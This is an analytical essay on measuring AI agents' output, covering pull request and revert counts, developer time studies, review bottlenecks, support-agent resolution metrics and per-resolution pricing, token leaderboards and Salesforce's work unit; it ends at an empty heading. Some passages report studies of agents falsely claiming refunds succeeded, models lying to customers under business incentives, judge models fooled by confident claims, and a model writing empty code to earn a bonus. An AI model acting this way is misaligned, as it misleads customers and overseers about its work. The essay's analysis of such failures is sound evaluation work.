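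Performance claims are unusually hard to judge by reading code. For ordinary changes, a revert is a more visible sign of failure. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed merged pull requests for 90 days and found signs of a revert for 6.1% of Codex's, 14.5% of Devin's and 11.5% of those by humans in the same projects. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code didn't differ detectably from the human rate. Kraishan identified reverts from the messages of later commits to each pull request's most-changed file, which misses rewrites not labelled as reverts and may count reverts of other changes to that file.

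Kraishan found no sign that agents' code needed more follow-up work per line than humans' code. According to Rahman and colleagues, reports from GitClear, a company that sells software for measuring developers, suggested that developers revise AI-assisted code more often. But those reports looked at total churn (how often developers change code again soon after writing it) across millions of lines, and total churn can rise for many reasons besides AI.

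Academic studies also disagree about how long agents' code survives. To find out why, Rahman and colleagues analysed the same 854,139 lines in 88 ways, varying choices such as what counts as a modification and whether to compare code within one project or across projects. Code from agents that developers supervise, mostly Copilot, lasted longer than human code in more of these analyses than expected by chance. For Devin, which works autonomously, whether the code outlasted human code depended on the method.

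The statistical choice that mattered most for Devin was whether to treat lines of code as independent. Developers often change many lines of a project in one commit, so a thousand lines that disappear together are much weaker evidence than a thousand that disappear separately. When Rahman and colleagues treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across projects showed that developers modified Devin's code sooner than human code. That number fell to 3 when they allowed for lines in one project changing together, which was no more than they got after shuffling the labels at random.

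A company that wants to count surviving changes should set its rules before it looks at the results, including the period, what counts as a rewrite and how to treat moved or renamed code. Survival is only a partial sign of quality, because code that nobody uses can survive for years. Rahman and colleagues also found that humans made most of the later modifications to agents' code under every method they tried, and the agent's own dashboard wouldn't include the time they spent.

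Nearly all the pull requests in the studies by Kraishan and by Ehsani and colleagues date from before August 2025. They are good evidence of how the measures behave, but too old to be reliable evidence of which agent is best today.

### Speed, value and what developers believe

A count of pull requests can't show how long the same work would have taken without an agent. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured AI's effect on task time in an experiment in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had believed that AI was saving them time, and on average they overestimated its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

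The result is now out of date because the tools have changed so much. METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first group. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their time hard to record.

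In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. METR suggests that people take on tasks that AI has made quick, such as building an interactive dashboard for a researcher's data, which would have taken far longer by hand but isn't important to the project. Each such task can add a pull request. The respondents weren't a representative sample, and METR warns that their answers may be too high.

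SPACE advises including a survey, but these findings show that developers were poor judges of how much time AI saved them, so a survey shouldn't be the only evidence of time saved. A survey is still a good way to learn whether reviews are exhausting developers or an agent's changes are hard to follow.

### Anthropic's case for merged pull requests

Vendors prefer to publish figures that favour their products. The most repeated early figure, that developers with GitHub Copilot finished a task 55% faster, came from GitHub's own researchers, who had 95 developers build one small web server. In a later field experiment in three organisations, the gain was roughly half as large, according to *Vibe Coding*.

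Anthropic makes a more careful case for its own metric in *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics*, which reports a 67% increase in merged pull requests per engineer per day as the company's staff adopted Claude Code. Anthropic concedes that pull requests are "an incomplete measure of developer velocity", but says it has found them to be a close proxy for shipping features, fixing bugs and pleasing users faster. It recommends using them alongside other measures, such as DORA's.

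Counting merged pull requests has considerable merit, since a pull request must at least be accepted before it is merged. Within one team whose habits stay the same, a pull request this month probably represents about as much work as one last month, so the trend can be informative. The count is also available every day, whereas customer satisfaction may take months to change.

The argument depends on engineers' habits staying the same, and an agent is likely to change them. If the average pull request became 40% smaller while the number rose by 67%, the total amount of change would be almost the same (1.67 × 0.6 = 1.00). Anthropic doesn't give the size of its pull requests or say how many it later reverted, and it has no comparison group of engineers without the tool. The increase may well reflect a real gain, especially as agents have improved so quickly, but 67% more merges doesn't necessarily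 mean 67% more useful software. A company that uses the proxy can check it by also tracking pull request size and reverts, and by grading a sample of merged changes.

### When review is the bottleneck

In his novel *The Goal* (1984), the management writer Eliyahu Goldratt argued that a factory's slowest step limits its total output. Speeding up any other step only piles up unfinished goods in front of the slow one. When agents write code and people review it, review is often the slowest step.

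Suppose a company's agents open 40 pull requests a day, and its reviewers have time to review 25, all of which they merge. The dashboard's count of opened pull requests is then 60% higher than the number merged. The backlog of unreviewed pull requests grows by 15 a day and reaches 300 after 20 working days.

Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, connects a queue's length to the time people or things spend in it:

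L = λW

L is the average number in the queue, λ is the average number that arrive each day and W is the average wait in days. The law applies to long-run averages, so it doesn't strictly fit a queue that keeps growing, but the same reasoning gives the wait for a new pull request. If reviewers take the oldest first and clear 25 a day, a pull request with 300 ahead of it waits 12 working days.

| Change | Opened per day | Merged per day | Backlog after 20 days | Wait for a new request |
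|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 25 | 300 | 12 days |
| Faster agents | 50 | 25 | 500 | 20 days |
| More time for review | 40 | 30 | 200 | 6.7 days |

Faster agents raise the number of opened pull requests by 25% but not the number merged. The extra speed may even do harm, because a change that waits 20 days is more likely to conflict with newer code. More review time raises the number merged by 20% without changing the number opened.

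The number of pull requests opened can also fall while the number merged rises. Suppose now that reviewers reject 40% of the pull requests they review, a little less than the 46% of bug fixes rejected in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), which covers four agents. Reviewers then merge only 15 of the 25 they review each day. Of the 40 opened each day, 24 are good and 16 are not. If automated tests stopped 15 of the bad ones before they were opened, the number opened would drop from 40 to 25, reviewers could review them all, and the number merged would rise from 15 to 24. Real tests would miss more bad changes and block some good ones, so the gain would be smaller.

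Real projects show signs of this bottleneck. Ehsani and colleagues examined 600 rejected pull requests from agents and found that 38% had closed without any meaningful human interaction. Some may not have deserved attention, but the agents' count still included them. Kraishan describes human attention as the scarce resource, and found that Copilot's pull requests drew an average of 3.6 human reviews each. The 18-minute median for accepted Codex pull requests is evidence against a bottleneck, since many projects apparently had no queue for them.

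Reviewers can also clear a queue by reading less. If they approved changes at a glance and got through 40 a day instead of 25, the backlog would stop growing and the merged count would rise by 60%. Automated reviewers carry a similar risk. Li and colleagues found that Copilot's own review bot wrote 91% of the bot reviews on Copilot's pull requests, and they warn that such a bot may miss errors made by the same company's coding agent. Merged pull requests are therefore a safer measure when the company also tracks defects and reverts.

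### Ways to raise each count

An agent or the person running it can raise all of these counts without producing any benefit. Researchers have already seen some of the methods in agents, usually as a by-product of ordinary work rather than a response to a target.

**Splitting changes** raises the number of commits and pull requests. When some managers at Uber set targets for the number of changes per month, engineers easily met them by making smaller changes, according to Orosz and Beck. The amount of code hardly changed, but the automated tests ran far more often and cost more. Agents splitting changes to meet a target is so far only a possibility, although an instruction to open more pull requests would probably cause it. Small changes aren't bad in themselves, since they are easier to review. One maintainer told an agent's user, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular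 PRs".

**Duplicate pull requests** raise the number opened, and agents produce them. Duplicates made up 23% of the rejected pull requests that Ehsani and colleagues examined. In one case, a maintainer closed a pull request because another had combined all the related changes. Two agents working independently on the same bug can easily produce duplicates, even if neither is aiming for a higher count.

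**Churn**, the repeated rewriting of code, raises line counts on dashboards that don't subtract deleted lines. Bai and colleagues saw agents edit the same files repeatedly, but these studies didn't test whether an agent would rewrite working code just to raise a line count. The closest observed case is the *DeepEyesV2* model that wrote empty code blocks for a bonus.

**Trivial fixes** raise the number of merged pull requests, which makes them harder to spot than the other methods. Li and colleagues found that documentation made up 21.3% of Codex's pull requests in popular projects, compared with 7.8% of humans'. Maintainers accept documentation more readily than code. These changes aren't necessarily trivial, since users may have asked for them and projects often lack good documentation. The evidence doesn't show whether agents pick easy changes because a dashboard counts merges. A company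 can guard against this by deciding which tasks an agent gets before counting its merges.

**Needless tests** raise counts of lines, commits and tests. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 23% of agents' commits touched test files, compared with 13% of other commits. Of the commits that touched test files, 36% of agents' commits added mocks, which are stand-ins for real parts of the software, compared with 26% of the others. Mocks are often sensible, but a test that replaces too much of the software can pass even when the software is broken.

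Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, measured whether agents' tests exercised the code the agents had written. They ran each project's tests with and without the agent's test changes. Coverage of the new code rose in only 35.9% of the Java pull requests that included test changes and 22.5% of the Python ones. In many of the remaining Java cases, existing tests already covered all the new code. That was rare in Python, where about three quarters of the pull requests without a gain added tests that missed the lines the agent had changed.

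Some of those tests may have checked other code that needed checking, and a second test of a covered line can still catch a new error. A coverage gain of zero is therefore a reason to review the tests, but not enough reason to delete them. But a company that rewards an agent for adding tests would credit them all equally, while error handling, which had some of the worst coverage in both languages, could remain untested.

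## Judge counts of tickets closed and conversations resolved

A customer-support agent can get credit for solving a problem when the customer doesn't respond, whereas a coding agent's pull request needs someone's approval, or at least a passed check, before it counts as merged. Several vendors also charge for each conversation their agent resolves, so the rule for counting resolutions can determine the bill as well as the figure on the dashboard.

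### Four ways to count a solved problem

Support dashboards mostly use four measures, which accept different things as evidence of success.

- Containment, also called deflection, is the share of conversations that no human took over.
- Assumed resolution counts a conversation if the customer stops writing after the agent's answer.
- Confirmed resolution counts it only if the customer says that the answer helped.
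- Judged resolution counts it if a language model reads the conversation and decides that the agent solved the problem.

Containment measures who handled the conversation, not how it went. Confirmed resolution is the strictest of the four measures, but it excludes everyone who got a good answer and left without saying so. Assumed resolution counts those people, but it also counts everyone who gave up.

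### What the vendors count and charge for

Fin is a support agent from the company formerly called Intercom. Sher's help page, *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, counts a resolution if the customer confirms that the answer was satisfactory or "exits the conversation without requesting further assistance". Typing "Ok thanks" is enough to confirm. Each resolution costs $0.99, whether confirmed or assumed. Sher says that a frustrated customer who leaves also costs $0.99, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. If a customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Fin deducts the charge. For companies that run Fin on another vendor's helpdesk software, Fin assumes a resolution after 24 hours of silence from the customer.

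Some handoffs to a person cost $0.99 too. Fin charges for a handoff if a company's written procedure for that kind of request calls for one. It doesn't charge if the customer asked for a human or if a general escalation rule applied. Two handoffs that look identical to the customer can therefore have different prices, depending on where an administrator wrote the instruction.

Zendesk, which sells helpdesk software, introduced three tiers of conversation in May 2026. An "assisted escalation" is one that the agent helped with before a human finished it. The other two tiers cover conversations in which the customer doesn't follow up for 72 hours. A language model then checks the text to judge whether the agent resolved the request satisfactorily. If the conversation passes, it is a "verified resolution", and if it fails, a "contained resolution". Only verified resolutions use up the subscribing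 company's paid allowance, so the model's verdict affects what the company pays. Zendesk doesn't publish its price per verified resolution. The allowance is $2 to $10 per staff seat per month, and Zendesk bills for anything beyond it unless an administrator turns that off.

Salesforce charges $2 for each resolution by its Agentforce Help Agent. In its launch announcement, the company promises no charge if the customer asks for a human or "walks away unhappy". Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* gives a looser formal definition, which came from Prasad Raje, a senior product executive at Salesforce. The session must have at least two turns of messages, and the customer's last feedback must not be explicitly negative. If the customer went on to a human, the last feedback must be explicitly positive. A customer who walks away unhappy without saying so meets these conditions.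 Once a chat passes two hours with no feedback and no request for a human, Salesforce counts it as resolved and charges for it. Martin asked about someone who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, and Raje replied that Salesforce can't see why a customer left.

Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* describes a stricter test. The agent must give a complete answer without handing the conversation over, and a model must classify the conversation as resolved. Atlassian doesn't charge for its agent yet but plans to charge per resolution.

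| Vendor | What happens if the customer goes silent | What the customer pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Fin | Counts as resolved, after 24 hours on other helpdesks | Confirmed and assumed resolutions and some handoffs, $0.99 each |
| Zendesk | A model judges the text after 72 hours | Verified resolutions, at a price agreed with sales |
| Salesforce | Counts as resolved after two hours in chat | Resolutions, $2 each |
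| Atlassian | A model judges the conversation | Nothing yet |

Some failures take much longer to appear than these waiting periods allow. A customer promised a refund may not look for it until the next bank statement. Fin's deduction can still apply then, even in a later billing period, but only if the customer finds the old conversation and continues it.

### A thousand conversations

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 conversations in a month. It passes 300 to a person, customers confirm 250 as solved, and the other 450 end without the customer saying whether the problem was solved. Containment, the share of conversations not passed to a person, is then 70%, and confirmed resolution is 25%. Both numbers are correct, so a vendor could quote the first and a sceptical buyer the second.

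The true figure depends on the 450 silent customers. If 40% of them (180 people) come back with the same problem, the agent solved at most 270 of the silent cases. Adding the 250 confirmed cases gives 520, or 52%. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that everyone who stayed away was satisfied. If half of the 270 had given up, the figure would be 38.5%.

Repeat contacts can also improve metrics that they should make worse. Suppose all 180 people start a new conversation, get the same useless answer and go silent again. The agent has then handled 1,180 conversations and contained 880 of them, so containment rises from 70% to about 75%. On Fin's price list, the bill rises from $693 to $871.20, although no more problems have been solved. If the 180 had returned to their original conversations instead, Fin would have deducted the first charges.

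A company that compares two agents by containment can pick the worse one. In the table, Agent A is the agent described above, and Agent B hands over more readily. The charges use Fin's $0.99 price. They assume that returning customers start new conversations, and they exclude the charges for those conversations.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed to a person | 300 | 400 |
| Confirmed as solved | 250 | 300 |
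| Ended in silence | 450 | 300 |
| Silent customers who came back | 180 | 30 |
| Containment | 70% | 60% |
| Solved by the agent | 52% | 57% |
| Charge | $693 | $594 |
| Charge per solved problem | $1.33 | $1.04 |

Agent B also saves more staff time in the end. If everyone who comes back eventually needs a person, staff handle 480 cases with Agent A and 430 with Agent B.

### What each rule favours

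The easiest way to raise containment is to make a human hard to reach. A company can hide the button for requesting one, or its agent can offer one more article before each transfer. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026, and 87% said that companies using generative AI for service must offer a way to reach a person. In another survey, Gartner (2026) found that only 27% would try a chatbot again after a bad experience, and it warned companies against "containment traps". A customer who can't reach a person raises this month's containment but may never use the agent again.

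Assumed resolution favours answering early. Fin charges if the customer doesn't reply to a guessed answer, but not if the customer doesn't reply to a clarifying question. So an agent that first asks which of two orders the customer means earns nothing if the customer then leaves, though it would have been paid for guessing. The difference is small in one conversation, but a developer who tuned an agent on the resolution count could easily end up with one that asks fewer clarifying questions.

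Counting by conversation rewards splitting a customer's requests across several chats. Fin charges at most once per conversation, however many questions the customer asks in it. A customer who wants a refund and a change of address counts once in a single chat, but twice if the agent asks for a separate chat about the address. Before its new tiers, Zendesk counted one person's visits through different channels, browsers or devices as separate interactions, according to *About automated resolutions for AI agents*. Someone who tried the chat window, gave up and sent a message from a phone could therefore count as two resolutions.

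Confirmed resolution is harder to inflate, though an agent can still do it by repeatedly asking "Did that help?" until people say yes just to end the questions. Like the other three measures, it also favours easy questions when each conversation counts the same, because a password reset then counts as much as a disputed payment.

People respond to such targets in the same way. A support team with a target for closed tickets has the same reason to hurry as the interviewers in Ridgway's employment office. CX Today's *Consumers Aren't Anti-AI; They're Anti-Bad Customer Service, Says Latest Ada Research* lists handling time among the usual efficiency metrics, and measuring it adds to the pressure. Cutting a call short improves the average, and if the caller rings back, the second call may be short too.

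Nothing here shows that a vendor has deliberately tuned its agent in these ways, but a count can be inflated without deliberate tuning. In a 2024 comment on Zendesk's help site, a customer with 14 support staff reported about 1,300 automated resolutions in 30 days, many of them false, against an allowance of 210. The customer hadn't changed its bot in years, but Zendesk had started to count and charge for what the bot was already doing. This is one customer's account, and it predates the current tiers.

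### Claimed and actual success

A customer may thank an agent for something it falsely says it did. If an agent writes that it has sent a refund, most people will say thank you and leave, and the conversation will count as a confirmed resolution whether or not the agent sent the refund.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents made such claims in 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Advani compared each agent's closing message with a final check of the database, which showed whether the agent had made the changes the customer needed. The agents failed in 1,730 runs. They told the customer they had succeeded in 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail failures, or about one in ten of all airline and retail runs.

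In telecom tasks, the figure was only 3% of failures. The simulated customer in those tasks could check the state of things independently, for example on their own device. Advani suggests this may have kept false claims down, though one such setting isn't enough to be sure. A support agent could give customers a similar chance to check by sending them a link to the refund record.

Advani also tested whether language models could spot the false claims, which matters for rules like Zendesk's and Atlassian's. Five judge models, given several kinds of instructions, never scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They tended to mark confident closing messages as true. A simple program trained on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. The judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old, and the study didn't test the vendors' own judges, which may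 be better. But even a more capable judge can't verify that a refund went through if it reads only the conversation.

Some false statements favour the company. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as service agents in cases where written policy entitled the customer to something, such as a refund to their card. The researchers asked each model a neutral question to confirm that it knew what the customer was owed, then gave it a business reason to prefer another result, without telling it to lie. Some models rarely made false claims, while others made them in several kinds of business. A customer who believes a false denial has no reason to keep writing, so assumed resolution would count the case as solved.

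When the researchers trained models with rewards that favoured the business, lying didn't increase by more than chance would explain, so it doesn't follow that rewarding resolutions teaches agents to lie. Training for honesty reduced lying.

### Results at Nubank and Klarna

Evidence from real customers is scarcer and comes mostly from the companies themselves. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) describe five agents at Nubank, a digital bank with over 100 million users, in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*. They track the self-service rate, which is the share of support needs that customers resolve without a human, and a satisfaction score from a survey right after the conversation. They warn that there is usually a trade-off between the two. A company can raise satisfaction by sending hard cases and frustrated customers straight to human staff, but this lowers the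 self-service rate.

In a randomised comparison with earlier versions, Nubank's new card-delivery agent raised self-service by 29 percentage points and satisfaction by 37, to 10 points below the score of expert human staff. Self-service can also rise when an agent traps customers, but the higher satisfaction makes that unlikely here. Satisfaction rose for all five agents and self-service for four. The debt-management agent remained furthest behind the human experts, which fits the general pattern that agents do worst on the hardest cases.

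Klarna, a Swedish payments company, made the best-known claims about a support agent in early 2024. OpenAI's *Klarna* reports that in its first month the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of the company's customer-service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time agents. Customer satisfaction was on par with human staff, repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and customers finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

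Most of these figures describe volume and speed. The drop from 11 minutes to 2 may partly reflect the assistant handling simpler questions. The fall in repeat inquiries is the most useful claim because it concerns customers whose problem came back, but OpenAI doesn't explain how Klarna identified a repeat.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that this had lowered quality. According to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), he promised that customers would always be able to reach a human and began a pilot with two remote workers. Klarna retreated from AI less than headlines suggested. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company still wasn't replacing employees who left, apart from hiring freelance service agents.

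By November 2025 Siemiatkowski was saying that the assistant did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Customer Experience Dive compared this with the company's accounts, in which customer service and operations cost $50 million in the third quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier. The savings may still be real, because active users grew by 32% over the same period and these costs by 19%, so the cost per active user fell by about 10%. The forecast for 2024 also held up fairly well. The Information reported that Klarna's filing for its stock market listing put that year's savings at $39 million.

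Quality is harder to judge. Klarna says satisfaction never dropped, while Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers complained of generic answers to complicated questions. Both can be true if most questions are simple and the assistant answers them well, because the average then stays high while people with difficult problems get worse service. Klarna could show whether this happened by publishing satisfaction and repeat contacts for each type of question.

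### The case for paying per resolution

The vendors' best argument for charging per resolution is that it gives them more reason to make the agent work than other ways of charging do. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists one plan that charges 10 cents for each ordinary action, so the vendor earns 20 cents from an agent that handles an order-status request in two actions and 50 cents from one that needs five. Another plan charges $2 per conversation, whether or not it helps anyone. With payment per resolution, the vendor gets nothing for extra steps and nothing when the customer asks for a human and leaves no positive feedback. Forrester's *Zendesk Relate 2026 Showed Why Agentic Customer Service Starts With Knowledge* agrees that paying for verified resolutions brings the vendor's income closer to the buyer's aims.

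Paying for resolutions is better than paying for messages or tool calls, and Fin's deduction for returning customers improves it further. Buyers can also check the count, since Zendesk's usage dashboard lists each ticket with its tier and Salesforce offers transcripts if a buyer disputes a charge. A transcript can show that Salesforce applied its rule correctly, but not whether a silent customer was happy.

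Headline resolution rates deserve more caution than the pricing model. Salesforce (2026), which agreed in June to buy Fin for about $3.6 billion, cites agents that resolve 76% of support volume on average. CX Today reports that in a survey by Ada, another vendor of support agents, only 26% of consumers said their last service contact was fully resolved without a human. The figures cover different companies and kinds of contact, so they don't contradict each other. But the first relies on sellers to count resolutions, while the second relies on customers, who are the only ones who know whether they still have the problem.

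A buyer can close much of that gap in the contract by asking for a deduction like Fin's whenever a customer returns with the same problem, by any channel, within, say, 30 days. The buyer can use its own customer records to link those contacts even when the vendor's software can't. In the example of 1,000 conversations, that clause would cut the number of paid resolutions from 700 to 520.

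## Learn from the token leaderboards and work units of 2026

In early 2026, some technology companies began to rank their staff by how many AI tokens they used. "Tokenmaxxing" soon became the name for using as many tokens as possible, in the belief that heavy use shows productivity or will impress colleagues and managers. By August, Meta and Amazon had closed their leaderboards, and Salesforce had proposed counting units of work instead of tokens. By December, Salesforce was reporting billions of units a quarter.

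### Meta and Amazon

A Meta employee built "Claudeonomics", a leaderboard that ranked the company's roughly 85,000 workers by token use. Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that the board recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Neither chief executive Mark Zuckerberg nor chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth made the top 250. Meta took the board down after The Information wrote about it. Axios' *Salesforce takes on "tokenmaxxing"*, published on April 15, 2026, describes the removal as recent.

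Sixty trillion tokens in 30 days is 2 trillion a day, or about 24 million per worker. For comparison, AT&T was using 8 billion tokens a day when it reorganized its AI systems to use small models, according to Constellation Research's *Salesforce's Agentic Work Unit* (2026).

One person using an agent can reach the daily average of 24 million tokens in a single long session. If the agent reprocesses 100,000 tokens of earlier text at each step, and the board counted that text each time, it needs about 240 steps. The total shows that Meta's staff used AI heavily, but not how much of that use was waste.

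The board's removal is well documented, but the reason is less certain. *The tokenmaxxing hype didn't last long* (2026), from LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, attributes the removal to concerns about rewarding token consumption over meaningful impact. Roytburg and Axios report only that the removal followed The Information's story. Both also say that an employee built the board, so its existence doesn't prove that Meta's management set out to rank people by tokens.

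The evidence of gaming is more direct at Amazon. On May 12, 2026, the Financial Times reported that employees were running the company's internal AI tool on trivial tasks to raise their token counts and climb a leaderboard. Amazon had told staff that token use would not affect performance reviews. Roytburg relates that several employees told the newspaper they worried managers were watching their token use anyway, and one described "so much pressure" to use the tools. Austin had warned of this kind of distrust.

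These accounts come from a few employees and don't establish how many people ran needless tasks or how many tokens they wasted. Amazon's later actions lend them some support. LeadDev reports that the company retired its KiroRank dashboard after employees began optimising for AI use itself, and that leaders warned staff not to "use AI just for the sake of using AI".

### Microsoft, Uber and Shopify

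LeadDev also lists Microsoft and Uber among the companies that dropped or retreated from token leaderboards, but gives less detail about them. For Microsoft, its evidence is an email from executive vice president Jay Parikh, seen by the news site 404 Media. Parikh wrote that "tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for" and warned that individual divisions would get targets and could face restrictions. The email documents a change of policy, but it doesn't show that Microsoft ever had an official leaderboard.

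Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said the company had moved beyond tokenmaxxing. Uber had found that maximising token use raised its AI costs without necessarily improving developers' productivity or business results. LeadDev gives no figures for either effect.

Shopify replaced its AI leaderboard with a "usage dashboard" to reduce competition, though staff could still see a count of AI use. It also added "circuit breakers", which catch runaway agents and flag unusual jumps in daily spending. Conaway (2026), in the DORA article *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, takes this account from Orosz's newsletter and considers Shopify's approach healthier than a leaderboard.

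That seems likely, but Conaway gives no figures on whether Shopify's staff wasted fewer tokens afterwards. GitHub's streak counters changed developers' habits without ranking anybody, so replacing a ranking with a plain display may reduce the pressure without removing it.

### How many companies count tokens

Organisations also use token counts outside leaderboards. In LeadDev's survey for its AI Impact Report 2026, 58% of respondents said their organisation measures the impact of AI by token use. LeadDev also reports that 57% consider this ineffective for judging real value and 19% rate tokenmaxxing as effective.

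If the 58% and the 57% are both shares of all respondents, the two groups must overlap, and at least 15% of respondents work for an organisation that uses a measure they consider ineffective. The true share could be much larger.

LeadDev's article doesn't state how many people answered the survey or how LeadDev chose them. The respondents probably follow LeadDev already, so they may not represent software companies as a whole. The best-known leaderboards have gone, but the survey fits poorly with LeadDev's verdict that tokenmaxxing is "already dying", because most respondents' organisations were still judging AI by tokens.

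### The case for leaderboards and DORA's reply

People who defend leaderboards point out that many developers are reluctant to use AI. In DORA's research, about 30% of developers trusted AI output only a little or not at all. Conaway accepts that a leaderboard can get reluctant developers to experiment, and that a team can't benefit from a tool nobody uses. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that most people won't try something new without an incentive, although he thought Amazon's didn't sound healthy.

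Heavy token use may also pay for itself. Bosworth said that Meta's best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive" as a result. If salary and tokens are the only costs, this doubles the cost of the engineer, so it pays off if his output more than doubles. At five times the output, each piece of work would cost 60% less.

But Bosworth was describing his best engineer, and didn't explain how he had measured the gain. A leaderboard would give the same rank to a colleague who spent as much on tokens but produced only 1.5 times as much as before, even though each piece of that colleague's work would be a third more expensive.

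The other argument for a leaderboard is that it reveals skilled users. The people with the highest counts may have found unusually effective ways to use agents, and the company can ask them to teach others. Conaway considers this a real benefit, but a high count could equally belong to someone who wastes tokens. Manu Narayan, the chief information officer of GitLab, told LeadDev that it is hard to know whether someone is sending a model so much text to lead the board or because the task needs it.

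Competition can also discourage top users from teaching their colleagues, even if the company identified them for that purpose. Conaway cites reports that some developers kept their best prompts and methods to themselves so that colleagues couldn't catch up.

Conaway also warns that employees can become stressed if they fear that low token counts will hurt their performance reviews, and that people who aim for high output may accept poor code without checking it carefully. Conaway agrees with a blog post by Adnan Masood, which argues that the teams with the largest token budgets often deliver only slightly more software at ten times the cost.

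DORA has studied software teams for over a decade, but Conaway's evidence for these harms is mostly journalism, blog posts and a podcast. The harms are plausible, and the reports from Amazon fit them, but nobody has yet compared similar teams with and without a leaderboard to test either the harms or the claimed benefits.

Conaway calls company-wide totals meaningless and individual scores harmful, and suggests counting tokens by team, application or use case. Managers could then see which kind of work uses the tokens, but teams would still have an incentive to waste tokens if managers ranked them by the count.

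Ankit Jain, founder of The Hangar, told LeadDev that the mistake was to let a metric for getting people started become one for managing their performance. If a company only wants reluctant staff to try agents, it can count the people who have used one on at least a few days that month. Everyone can reach that threshold without using many tokens, and using more after that doesn't raise the count. The count won't identify the most skilled users, but managers can look for them among people whose finished work is good.

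### Who did the gaming

Jain has seen people leave idle agents running, ask a model questions they could already answer, split work into more turns than it needed and choose expensive reasoning for trivial tasks. Conaway mentions reports of developers who ran agents on nonsense projects to stay above their company's average. In all these cases, a person deliberately used an agent to raise the number. None of the reports describes an agent wasting tokens to improve its own position.

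The leaderboards are therefore evidence about ranking people, not about what an agent would do if a developer trained it to use more tokens. The best evidence on that comes from the training experiments that rewarded tool calls.

Employees who game a token leaderboard can still lead their company to choose the wrong agent. Suppose they can use either of two agents, and one writes three times as much text for the same result. Its users rise faster on the leaderboard, so employees have a reason to prefer it. When the company decides which contract to renew, that agent's usage chart will look like evidence of popularity.

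### Salesforce's Agentic Work Unit

Matt Calkins, the chief executive of the software company Appian, told Axios that tokenmaxxing was like the Soviet Union judging chandeliers by their weight. Salesforce had made a similar argument on February 25, 2026, when it introduced a replacement metric. *The Agentic Work Unit* (2026) says that tokens measure "how much an AI talks", not the work it completes. It defines the new unit as "one discrete task accomplished by an AI agent". Processing a prompt, completing a reasoning chain and, "most importantly", invoking a tool all count.

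The events on this list don't match the definition very well, because an accomplished task is an output, while processing a prompt and invoking a tool are activities. A model processes a prompt whenever somebody sends it one, even if its answer is useless. Salesforce's *What is an Agentic Work Unit (AWU)?* also describes the unit as a metric for the "breadth of activity" on the company's platform, a description that fits the three events better.

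Other descriptions make the unit sound closer to finished work. Constellation Research mentions decisions made, records updated and workflows triggered, and CX Dive mentions a task reasoned through, a decision made or an action taken. Salesforce told Axios that it uses a complex formula with an output unique to each customer. A total across customers means little if the formula itself differs between them, and if the formula is the same for everyone, Salesforce could publish it.

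Conaway welcomes the unit as a way to look at the impact of work separately from the computing power used. The published definition doesn't support this, because it doesn't require the work to have had any impact.

### A failed refund and its retries

Suppose a customer asks for a refund and the agent calls the refund system. If the call works, the run has one prompt, one chain of reasoning and one tool call. If the call fails and the agent retries it ten times without success, the run has 11 tool calls and the customer doesn't get a refund. The table shows how many units each run would count as under four readings of Salesforce's definition.

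| What counts as a unit | Refund made | Refund failed after ten retries |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt, one chain of reasoning and every tool call | 3 | 13 |
| The prompt, every tool call and a new chain of reasoning before each call | 3 | 23 |
| The prompt, one chain of reasoning and successful tool calls | 3 | 2 |
| The customer's request, if the agent fulfils it | 1 | 0 |

The phrase "a tool invoked" suggests that every call counts, whatever its result. On that reading, the failed run earns at least four times as many units as the successful one. The word "accomplished" suggests that failed calls don't count, in which case the successful run earns more.

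The definition also doesn't specify whether a prompt and the resulting tool call are one task or two, or where one chain of reasoning ends and the next begins. "Most importantly" could mean that tool calls carry more weight in the formula, or could just be emphasis.

Salesforce may well have an internal rule that excludes failed calls and retries. A customer who can see their own units could test this by giving an agent a harmless tool that always fails and checking how much the count rises.

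### The ratio of work units to tokens

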